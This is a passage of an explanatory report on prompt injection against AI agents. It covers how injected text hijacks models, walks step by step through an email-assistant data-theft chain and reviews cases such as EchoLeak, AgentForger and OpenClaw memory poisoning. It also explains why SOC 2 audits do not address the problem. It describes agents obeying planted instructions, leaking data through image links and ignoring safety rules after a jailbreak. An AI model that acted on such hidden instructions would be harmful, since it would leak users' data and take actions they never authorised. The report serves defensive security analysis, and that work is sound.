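# Prompt injection against AI agents, and real-time input filtering as a required security control

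## What is prompt injection, and why are AI agents open to it?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to an AI model makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The text can be typed into a chatbot or placed in a web page, email or shared document that the model reads. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, not a password or a bug in the surrounding software. People who build products on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have known about the problem since 2022, but nobody has found a complete remedy.

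Prompt injection against a chatbot that can only talk usually produces an embarrassing answer. It can do more harm against AI agents, which send email, run code and move data on their users' behalf. Companies now sell such agents to other companies, whose security staff want evidence that the product is safe to connect to their mail and files. Some newer security standards list real-time input filtering for this purpose. The filter is software that inspects text before it reaches the model, then passes, flags, alters or blocks it. Whether filtering should be required depends a good deal on how the attack works, which in turn depends on how a model processes text.

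### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) that software converts into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model predicts a likely next one, adds it to the end, and repeats. That sequence contains all the information the model has about the current task. It usually starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the product is for and how it should behave. Then come the user's request, any documents the software has looked up, and the results of any tools the model has used. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Simon Willison (2025) describes the input as "literally a list of integers" and writes that any difference between the developer's instructions and a stranger's text gets flattened into that list.

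*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually use tags to divide the sequence into roles such as system, user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. Each role has a level of authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and the model has to learn to treat text according to its tag.

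Ye and colleagues tested how well that learning holds. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. The wording outweighed the tags even when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probability of reasoning was again 85%, and the probability of user text, now the correct answer, was 2%.

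The gardening conversation is a single case, and this kind of classifier shows what a model represents internally, which may not be what drives its behaviour. Two other results make the explanation more convincing. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. And when Ye and colleagues reworded one family of attack texts to keep the argument but remove the style that imitated a trusted role, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

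They also distinguish two reasons a model may resist an injected instruction. It may recognise that the text came from a web page, or it may recognise a familiar trick from its training. Recognising the source would work however the instruction is worded, but recognising the trick works only until somebody invents a new one. Testing a defence only with known tricks cannot show which the model is doing.

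### Discovery and naming

The earliest documented report of prompt injection is from 3 May 2022, when Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, and it kept the exchange private until 22 September. This is Preamble's own account, but Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, also dates the first report to May 2022 and credits it to Jon Cefalu.

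The flaw was already public when Preamble published, because Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter on 11 or 12 September 2022. (The copy of the post in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is dated 12 September, but Willison, writing that day, said it was from the day before; time zones probably explain the difference.) Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage contained an order to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did the same after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the passage might contain tricks. On 12 September, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

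Goodside's examples are direct injection, in which the user types in the attack and the developer is the victim. Willison, for instance, got a translation prompt to print its own instructions, which a company might have preferred to keep secret. This was more a nuisance than a danger. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* acknowledges that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because models then had no connection to outside systems.

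### What an agent adds

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and using tools to carry out a task. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey of 85 papers, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) say an agent must be able to take in input from its surroundings, plan and carry out several steps, call tools or run code, and update its memory or state according to what happened. They credit ReAct, an early framework, with making this design practical by breaking a task into cycles of thought, action and observation.

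At each step of the loop, the model reads the sequence so far and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, such as send an email or read a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the sequence. The model then reads the longer sequence, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or someone stops it.

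An agent therefore reads a lot of text that its user has never seen, and it reads that text in the same sequence as its instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of trust that is now standard in research on prompt injection. The system prompt is trusted, and the user's own words are trusted with some reservations. Everything else is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the developer or user could have written. This includes web pages, emails, files, tool results, messages from other agents, and the agent's own stored memory, where an attacker's words may have been saved earlier.

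An agent's output is different too. Narisetty and colleagues write that when an agent follows planted instructions, "the damage is not a bad sentence but an action", such as leaking a record, deleting a database row or transferring money. They therefore see the problem as one of authorisation, of who may cause an action, and only secondarily as one of harmful content.

### Indirect injection, and how jailbreaking differs

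Indirect injection is prompt injection placed in content that the agent reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, as companies were beginning to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They observed that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing. Once a system retrieves text by itself, an attacker can plant instructions where the system is likely to find them, without accessing the system directly.

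Greshake and colleagues described several ways to get malicious instructions to an AI assistant. An attacker can put them on a web page that a search may return, or in a code repository that a programming assistant draws on. The attacker can also send them directly, most simply by emailing someone whose assistant reads the mail. Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page could steer it even when the user could not see them. The possible harms they listed included theft of private data, fraud, slanted summaries, and messages that spread from mailbox to mailbox because the assistant can both read and send. They also noticed that an attacker might need only to state a goal, leaving the model to work out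 the steps.

These were demonstrations on the systems of early 2023, without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it works. Another of their routes, in which an attacker tricks users into pasting a planted passage into the chat, is hard to classify. The text arrives in the user's turn, as in direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the user is the victim. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness in any scheme that trusts whatever the user enters.

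Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In March 2024, Willison proposed that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from another source. He also thought that the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can access.

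Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a role with more authority than the user has. Many products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has carried out a direct injection and a jailbreak at once.

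For someone buying or auditing a filter, however, Willison's distinction is the useful one. A detector trained on jailbreaks learns to recognize attempts to obtain forbidden material. But an attacker's email might contain only a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address. Nothing in that request is forbidden, and a manager might send the same sentence to their own assistant on any working day. It is an attack only because of who wrote it, which may not be clear from the words alone.

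### The email assistant

To see where such an attack could fail, suppose an employee has an assistant that can read their mailbox, open their documents and send email in their name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent built into its web browser, uses almost the same hypothetical example.

1. The attacker sends the employee an email. Somewhere in the text is an instruction to find the employee's tax documents and forward them to an address that the attacker controls. The mail system could stop the message here, as it stops spam, but the message carries no virus and need not contain a suspicious link.
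2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and the software starts the agent with a set of tools. Summarising requires only reading. If the software withholds the tool for sending mail during this task, the documents cannot leave by email.
3. The model issues a tool call to fetch the unread messages, and the mail software returns their text. Before that text joins the model's sequence, an input filter can inspect it and remove the attacker's message.
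4. The model reads the messages, in one sequence with the system prompt and the employee's request. If it treats the planted instruction as one more thing to summarise, the attack ends. In this example it takes the instruction as an order.
5. The model issues a tool call to open the tax documents. If the assistant has no permission to open files outside the mailbox, the call fails.
6. The model issues a tool call to send the documents to the attacker's address. Software outside the model can check this call against a fixed rule, for instance that no attachment may go to an address the employee has never written to. It can also show the employee the draft and wait for approval.
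7. The mail software sends the message. The model then writes its summary, perhaps omitting the attacker's email, and the employee notices nothing. Only a record of tool calls that somebody actually reviews can now reveal the loss, too late for these documents but perhaps in time for the next ones.

The assistant is vulnerable to data theft because it combines three features that Willison says together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that lacks any one of these cannot leak private data in this way, though it might still do other damage, such as deleting files.

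OpenAI found a similar attack on its own browser agent by building an automated attacker, a language model trained by trial and error to find injections that work. The attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the finding to harden the agent. The test shows that a commercial agent would carry out the whole chain of steps because of one email. It is not a good guide to what a criminal would manage, because the automated attacker could study the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders do not see.

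Anything in the list that could stop the attack is a possible control, a measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk and that an auditor can examine. Three figures describe how well controls work. The detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

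Detection and false alarm rates describe the filter and are measured where the fetched messages pass through it, while the attack success rate describes the whole system and is measured by whether the documents reach the attacker. A system can have a poor detection rate and still have a low attack success rate, because the model may ignore an injection that the filter misses, or a rule may block the outgoing email. Even a small false alarm rate matters. If the employee receives 100 harmless emails a day, a 1% false alarm rate means the filter flags one genuine message a day on average. If the filter blocks what it flags, that message will be missing from the summary.

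### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Many of the measures listed above are partial, and a reader with a background in web security may wonder why nobody fixes the model itself, since programmers did find a proper fix for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a user name, straight into an unfinished SQL statement. A visitor who types the right punctuation instead of a name can end the statement early and add their own command, such as one that deletes a table.

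Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a complete statement with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The statement's structure is already fixed when the name arrives, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains, without anyone having to recognise malicious names.

When Willison named the attack, he hoped models would take instructions in one field and data in another, and treat the two differently. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instructions and input, and that injections placed in the input field still worked. Four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-field solution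 would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the design of language models at the time.

Narisetty and colleagues trace both attacks to an older kind of flaw, which arises when one channel carries both commands and data. In the 1990s, attackers overflowed a program's memory so that their data spilled into the part that controls execution. In the 2000s, they inserted commands into database queries and web pages. Each time, the lasting fix was structural rather than an attempt to detect malicious input. Database queries can be fixed this way because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a program determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

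The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, considers the analogy dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This looks like data turning into a command, as in SQL injection, but he argues that neither category exists inside a model and there is "only ever 'next token'". In his view, detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

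He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. The email assistant fits this description because it is allowed to open the employee's documents and send mail in their name, and an attacker who is allowed to do neither gets it to do both. Developers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can repair this one, and advises them to limit what the system can do when someone confuses it. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

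David C writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and OpenAI likewise calls a full solution unlikely. Narisetty and colleagues go further and state that developers cannot enforce the separation inside the model. That seems too strong to me, because measurements of current models cannot rule out a future design that tracks the source of every token in a way that wording cannot override. Preamble reports having proposed something similar early on, with separate trusted and untrusted tokens. However, role tags are today's version of the idea, and in experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of the text overrode them.

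Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully solve the problem, because people sometimes want an agent to act on what it reads. Databases never had this difficulty, since a surname in a web form is never supposed to be a command. An employee who tells an assistant to deal with the inbox is asking it to carry out other people's requests, within limits the employee hasn't stated. OpenAI advises against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Willison argued in 2023 that models are useful because they follow instructions, so developers need them to stay somewhat gullible.

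David C is also concerned because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they don't design for prompt injection.

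## What attacks on working agents have been recorded?

Public records so far contain few signs of a wave of attacks on working agents. News coverage can give a different impression, because journalists and security companies use "attack" for demonstrations, attempts and losses alike. In a demonstration, researchers make a real product misbehave on accounts they control and then tell the vendor. In an attempt, somebody puts hostile text where other people's agents may read it, whether or not any agent obeys. In a loss, an agent obeys and somebody is worse off as a result. Demonstrations are plentiful, but confirmed losses are hard to find. Researchers have also counted thousands of attempts, though most were the work of website owners rather than thieves.

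The cases also differ in how the hostile text reached the model, which determines where a filter would have to be placed. A filter that checks only what the user types would miss an email that the agent fetches, while one that checks only fetched content would miss hostile text that some attackers have managed to put in the user's own message.

### Demonstrations on real products

Johann Rehberger published about one attack demonstration a day in August 2025. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists ten products or product families that Rehberger had covered by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

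Rehberger reported on 1 August that an injection could steal a user's ChatGPT history by making ChatGPT display an image. To display an image, a program requests it from a web address, and whoever runs the server at that address sees the whole request, including any private data the model has written into the address. OpenAI allowed images only from approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft hosting service where anyone could open an account.

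### EchoLeak

Researchers had already used an image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot can read whatever email and files its user can read. In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built an attack on Copilot, which they named EchoLeak, that required only an email address and a victim who used Copilot normally. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

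The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like routine business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents that seem relevant. Instructions in the email tell the model to write the most sensitive details in its context into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything and sees, at most, a broken image. Copilot does not cite the email as a source because the instructions also tell it not to.

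Microsoft had safeguards against this. An injection detector inspected incoming text, and according to Reddy and Gujral it would have flagged a crude order to ignore previous instructions. It missed the Aim Labs email, which read like a request to the human recipient. Other software removed external links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every standard way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Teams service that could fetch outside addresses on request, so the researchers used it as a relay.

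Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link involved from incoming external content. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

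EchoLeak had no victims, according to Microsoft, so it was a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" refers to the product it targeted. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted that product by mid-2024.

The hostile text was in an email that the agent fetched, and Microsoft already had a filter on fetched content. A carefully worded email can therefore get past a filter even when the filter is in the right place. One miss doesn't prove that the filter was useless, because it may have stopped other attacks.

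### The attacks of July 2026

In July 2026, several teams published attacks on agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four in about ten days. Three days after that article appeared, the security company Zenity announced another, AgentForger, in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

AgentForger affected Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets a company's staff create their own agents. The attacker sent an employee a normal-looking link to ChatGPT. Clicking it put the attacker's text into the prompt, and ChatGPT's Agent Builder then created, authorised and started a new agent without asking for confirmation. The new agent had the employee's access to company systems, its approval steps were switched off, and it took instructions from the attacker. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. According to Zenity, every organisation using Workspace Agents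 was vulnerable until then, though this does not mean that any were attacked.

A filter on emails and web pages would not have checked the hostile text, because it arrived as the user's own prompt, even though the employee had not written it. A filter on user prompts would have checked it but might not have flagged it, since requests to create agents are normal in an agent builder.

One of the July attacks in Constantin's article used a forged click rather than hostile text. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the user's browser could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was genuine. Another extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated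 the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking. The attack isn't prompt injection, and no text filter could have stopped it, because the instructions that Claude followed were Anthropic's own.

The *AI Security Report 2026*, published on 14 July 2026 by the research group of Check Point, a large security company, covers two further demonstrations. In one, researchers used a calendar invitation to make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, reveal a user's saved passwords. As in EchoLeak, the attack came through content the agent fetched.

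The other demonstration was on OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. A user with no special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary messages on Discord, a chat service, and gradually filled its long-term memory with notes that it trusted. Eventually the agent ranked this user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update that opened the host machine to remote control. It had refused the same command before the notes built up. Check Point classes this as memory poisoning rather than prompt injection because the effect lasts from one session to the next. It poses a similar problem for filtering, though, because the text entered through chat and came back later from storage. A filter that checked each message separately might have found nothing wrong.

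### Attempts on the open web

The most careful count of attempts is by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions. Many harmless pages, such as tutorials and news about the attack, also contain these phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar ones in groups. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

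That is about one page in 124,000, or one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for machines connected to the internet, which brought their total to about 15,400. But they retrieved only matching pages from those services, so only the Common Crawl figures measure prevalence.

Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. The site's own operator had placed 81% of the ones in Common Crawl, and more than half of those were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but visitors don't see. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply and the site hosts, such as job postings. Only 220, about 2%, were in comments and similar contributions from users. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's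 content, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues see a dispute between website owners and visiting agents, in which the injections cause more friction than control. In their tests on 13 models, compliance with the injections never exceeded 8%.

A search for familiar phrases cannot find injections that avoid them, so this count might well have missed the EchoLeak email. Common Crawl also covers only public web pages, while an attacker with a particular victim in mind would be more likely to put the text in a mailbox, calendar or shared document. The figures are therefore a minimum for the public web and do not measure injections in email.

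All these injections would reach an agent as fetched content, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. A filter therefore has to inspect exactly what the model will receive, which may be quite different from what a person sees on the screen.

Security companies have found a small number of plainly criminal attempts. Check Point cites ten verified cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites, aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys (the passwords that programs use to access a service). Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* describes the same research. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reports injections on live web pages, including text on a scam page meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the scammer's advertisement. In a bulletin of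 25 May, Check Point Research (2026) also mentioned phishing campaigns that use indirect injection.

Legitimate businesses have also used prompt injection, to get better recommendations from AI assistants. According to Check Point, Microsoft found 50 cases from 31 companies that had put instructions in the "Summarize with AI" links on their websites. One click on such a link added a lasting note to the AI's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. Much as in AgentForger, the text arrived through a link the user had clicked, and a user who wanted a summary would have had little reason to suspect it.

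*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for sensitive data from the local machine and for the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was a measure against abuse of its services and that it would stop. Its motive resembles that of the website owners in the Common Crawl data, but requesting a user's local data is far more intrusive than asking a bot for random numbers. The prompts came from the service provider, so a filter on what the user typed would not have caught them.

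### What Check Point's sensors can and cannot see

Check Point also monitors prompts with its own AI security products. It reports that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May. The detection rate for short payloads stayed about level, so the fivefold increase does not apply to prompt injection as a whole.

Check Point is interested in long payloads because an indirect injection is likely to come wrapped in a web page, document or tool result. It concludes that the rise is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat. The figures don't support a much stronger conclusion, because length is only a rough sign of where text came from. A user can paste in a long document, and an attacker can send a short email.

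These sensors record a detector's verdict on a piece of text. They do not count attacks that the detector misses or any that do not pass through Check Point's products. A detection also does not show whether the agent obeyed, or whether the text's author was a criminal, a website owner or a security team running a test. Some detections will be false alarms. This matters a good deal when the total is below 1%, because wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in 200 could account for half of it.

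Check Point notes that prompts became longer as companies adopted agents, which may also explain part of the rise. If the 1% is a share of all prompts, a shift towards longer ones would raise it even if long prompts were no more likely to be malicious than before. The accompanying chart plots a median monthly rate but doesn't give the number of prompts or customers, so readers can't use it to determine whether this happened or how many attacks there were.

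Check Point's 1% and the figure of one web page in 124,000 measure different things. Check Point looked at text that people and agents sent to a model, while the other figure covers web pages, most of which no agent reads. The two are not entirely separate evidence, because Check Point cites the count by Khodayari and colleagues alongside its own data to argue that injection has moved from proof of concept to routine use. Website owners were responsible for most of that count, so it only weakly supports a claim about attackers.

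### Tools for sale to criminals

Criminals are at least preparing to use indirect prompt injection. In *Notes from Underground*, the email security company Proofpoint describes tools for it that sellers advertise on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Underhill (2026) covered the development for a wider audience on 13 August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

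The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions that a person is unlikely to notice but an agent may read. Proofpoint examined samples designed to make a mail assistant upload financial data or send out spreadsheets. One PDF looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and contained no malicious code, only a sentence addressed to an AI. As expected, it was not flagged by any of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many of them.

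The calendar tool is perhaps the most worrying, because Proofpoint found that an invitation could appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. An agent asked to summarise the week's meetings would then read the attacker's text. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, which would appear on websites that the attacker does not control. All of these routes rely on content that the agent fetches.

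Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would even process the instructions in one of the PDFs. A forum advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, since criminals also cheat each other. Proofpoint writes that the "vast majority" of reporting on prompt injection has come from research and speculation, not from exploitation in the wild. It speculates that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because tricking people still works very well.

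### Cases with real victims

ClawHavoc, which Check Point describes, comes closest to a documented large-scale loss. OpenClaw users can add abilities to their agent by downloading "skills" from an online store. Someone put 44 malicious skills in the store, and users downloaded them more than 12,500 times. Each download quietly installed a program that steals passwords and other credentials.

The harm from ClawHavoc is much more concrete than the harm from EchoLeak, although there may have been fewer victims than the 12,500 downloads suggest, because some people may have downloaded several skills and some downloads may have been by researchers. It is also doubtful whether ClawHavoc counts as prompt injection. Check Point treats it as a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a component that the victim installs. The hostile material was in the skills themselves, not in a prompt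 or a page that the agent fetched during a task. To catch it, the store or the user's computer would have had to scan the skills before installation, which is closer to what antivirus software does than to what a prompt filter does. Check Point also examined 221 other skills in the store and found that 70% asked for more credentials than they needed.

Other incidents have clear victims but an even weaker connection to injection. Check Point reports that one person used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies, running more than 5,000 automated commands. The attacker put instructions in a file that the coding agent loads at the start of every session, so that it would ignore its safety rules. This was a jailbreak rather than an injection because the agent was the attacker's own, and a filter protecting the agencies' AI products would have made no difference.

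The same caution applies to one of the latest incidents. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an AI agent that tried to obtain Perplexity's cloud credentials. Perplexity blocked the attempt, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. The AI agent was the attacker in this incident, and the stolen credentials alone are not evidence that anyone injected instructions into an agent belonging to the victims.

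The shortage of confirmed losses is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it would be for most crimes, because victims may not notice these attacks. A company notices ransomware because its files stop opening, but an employee whose assistant leaked documents in an attack like EchoLeak would have seen a normal answer with a broken image and would probably have kept working.

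## Why does SOC 2 not mention prompt injection?

Business buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to evaluate a vendor's security, as Underhill reports in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (2026). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued the criteria for those audits in 2017. The criteria do not mention prompt injection, partly because of their age and partly because they leave the choice of nearly every specific measure to the vendor.

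### What a SOC 2 report is

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 as a separate way to assure companies that the systems they had moved to outside providers and the cloud were reliable. Providers had been giving these customers reports written under standards for financial reporting. Those reports suited a payroll processor, whose mistakes could distort a client's accounts, but they did not cover the reliability of systems more broadly. This history comes from slides for the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), whose speakers included the current chair of the responsible AICPA group and his predecessor.

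Only a certified public accountant (CPA) can issue a SOC 2 report. In it, the accountant gives a professional opinion on the vendor's controls, much as an auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts. SOC 2 is not a certification, according to the panel's slides, though vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

The vendor's management first writes a description of the system and asserts that its controls are adequate. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on that description and on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. For example, the Type 2 report of Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, covers 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025.

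The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation), confidentiality and privacy. There are 61 criteria, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, an article for the compliance software company Secureframe. The 33 for security are called the common criteria because they also apply to the other categories. Every report includes security, and the vendor adds other categories according to what it has promised its customers.

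According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a vendor's objectives in a SOC 2 audit are to meet its commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them. These commitments are usually in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. The vendor then chooses its own controls. Drata, another compliance software company, tells its users that the criteria do not prescribe a specific set and that organisations base theirs on the risks they perceive.

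Suppose the vendor of the email assistant described earlier has promised to protect customers' data from unauthorised access. It requires staff to use two-factor authentication, encrypts stored mail, closes the accounts of people who leave and scans its servers for known flaws. An accountant tests these controls over a year, finds that they worked and issues a favourable opinion. That opinion could be correct even though none of these controls would have stopped the planted email, because the attacker did not need a login, an encryption key or an unpatched server.

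### Criteria and points of focus

A SOC 2 criterion is an outcome that the vendor's controls must achieve. The points of focus printed beneath each criterion illustrate what to consider, but they are not requirements. For example, criterion CC6.8 requires controls that prevent malicious software or detect and deal with it, and one of its points of focus concerns antivirus products. A vendor that keeps malicious software out by other means can meet the criterion without buying an antivirus product.

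The AICPA explains that some points of focus may not suit a particular vendor, whose management can adapt them or consider other things instead. Nobody using the criteria has to assess whether the vendor has addressed each point. *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a summary by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, describes the test as whether the vendor's controls materially meet the criteria. A claim that "SOC 2 requires" a particular product is therefore usually wrong. Auditors still use the points of focus to shape their testing, as Fitzgerald notes.

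This gives the AICPA two ways to respond to a new threat. It can change a criterion, which alters what every vendor has to achieve, or add a point of focus and leave the criteria alone. In autumn 2022 it revised only the points of focus. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists the changes, which included more detailed advice on assessing threats and vulnerabilities and a new point on software patches. The AICPA also added a point on threats to the recovery of data, which EY attributes to the increase in ransomware attacks. So the AICPA had already written guidance with a particular kind of attack in mind.

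Accounting firms differed slightly on how much vendors had to do in response. EY warned that vendors might need to change their controls and disclosures. In *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates*, written for the accounting firm Crowe, Hicks and Dettloff told vendors they could keep their existing controls. Drata likewise said the updates to its own library of controls were not mandatory. Both positions are consistent with the rules, because a vendor can consider a new point of focus and conclude that nothing needs to change.

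### The dates side by side

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The AICPA introduces SOC 2 |
| 2017 | The AICPA issues the current criteria |
| May 2022 | Preamble privately reports prompt injection to OpenAI |
| 12 September 2022 | Willison names the attack |
| October 2022 | The AICPA revises the points of focus |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect injection |
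| October 2026 | The AICPA proposes new criteria, with points of focus on AI |
| 31 December 2027 | Proposed start date for the new criteria |

The exact day of the 2022 revision is hard to establish. Baker Tilly's *AICPA releases updated SOC 2 guide* dates the accompanying guide to 15 October, while BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* puts the update in late October. Hicks and Dettloff date the various documents to October and November. EY was already describing the revised points on 2 November, so they probably appeared five to seven weeks after Willison named the attack.

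That was too little time for a professional committee to notice a series of posts about GPT-3, agree on what they meant for auditors and draft new guidance. The committee also had little reason to hurry, because few vendors were selling products built on language models at the time.

### Was the attack unknown?

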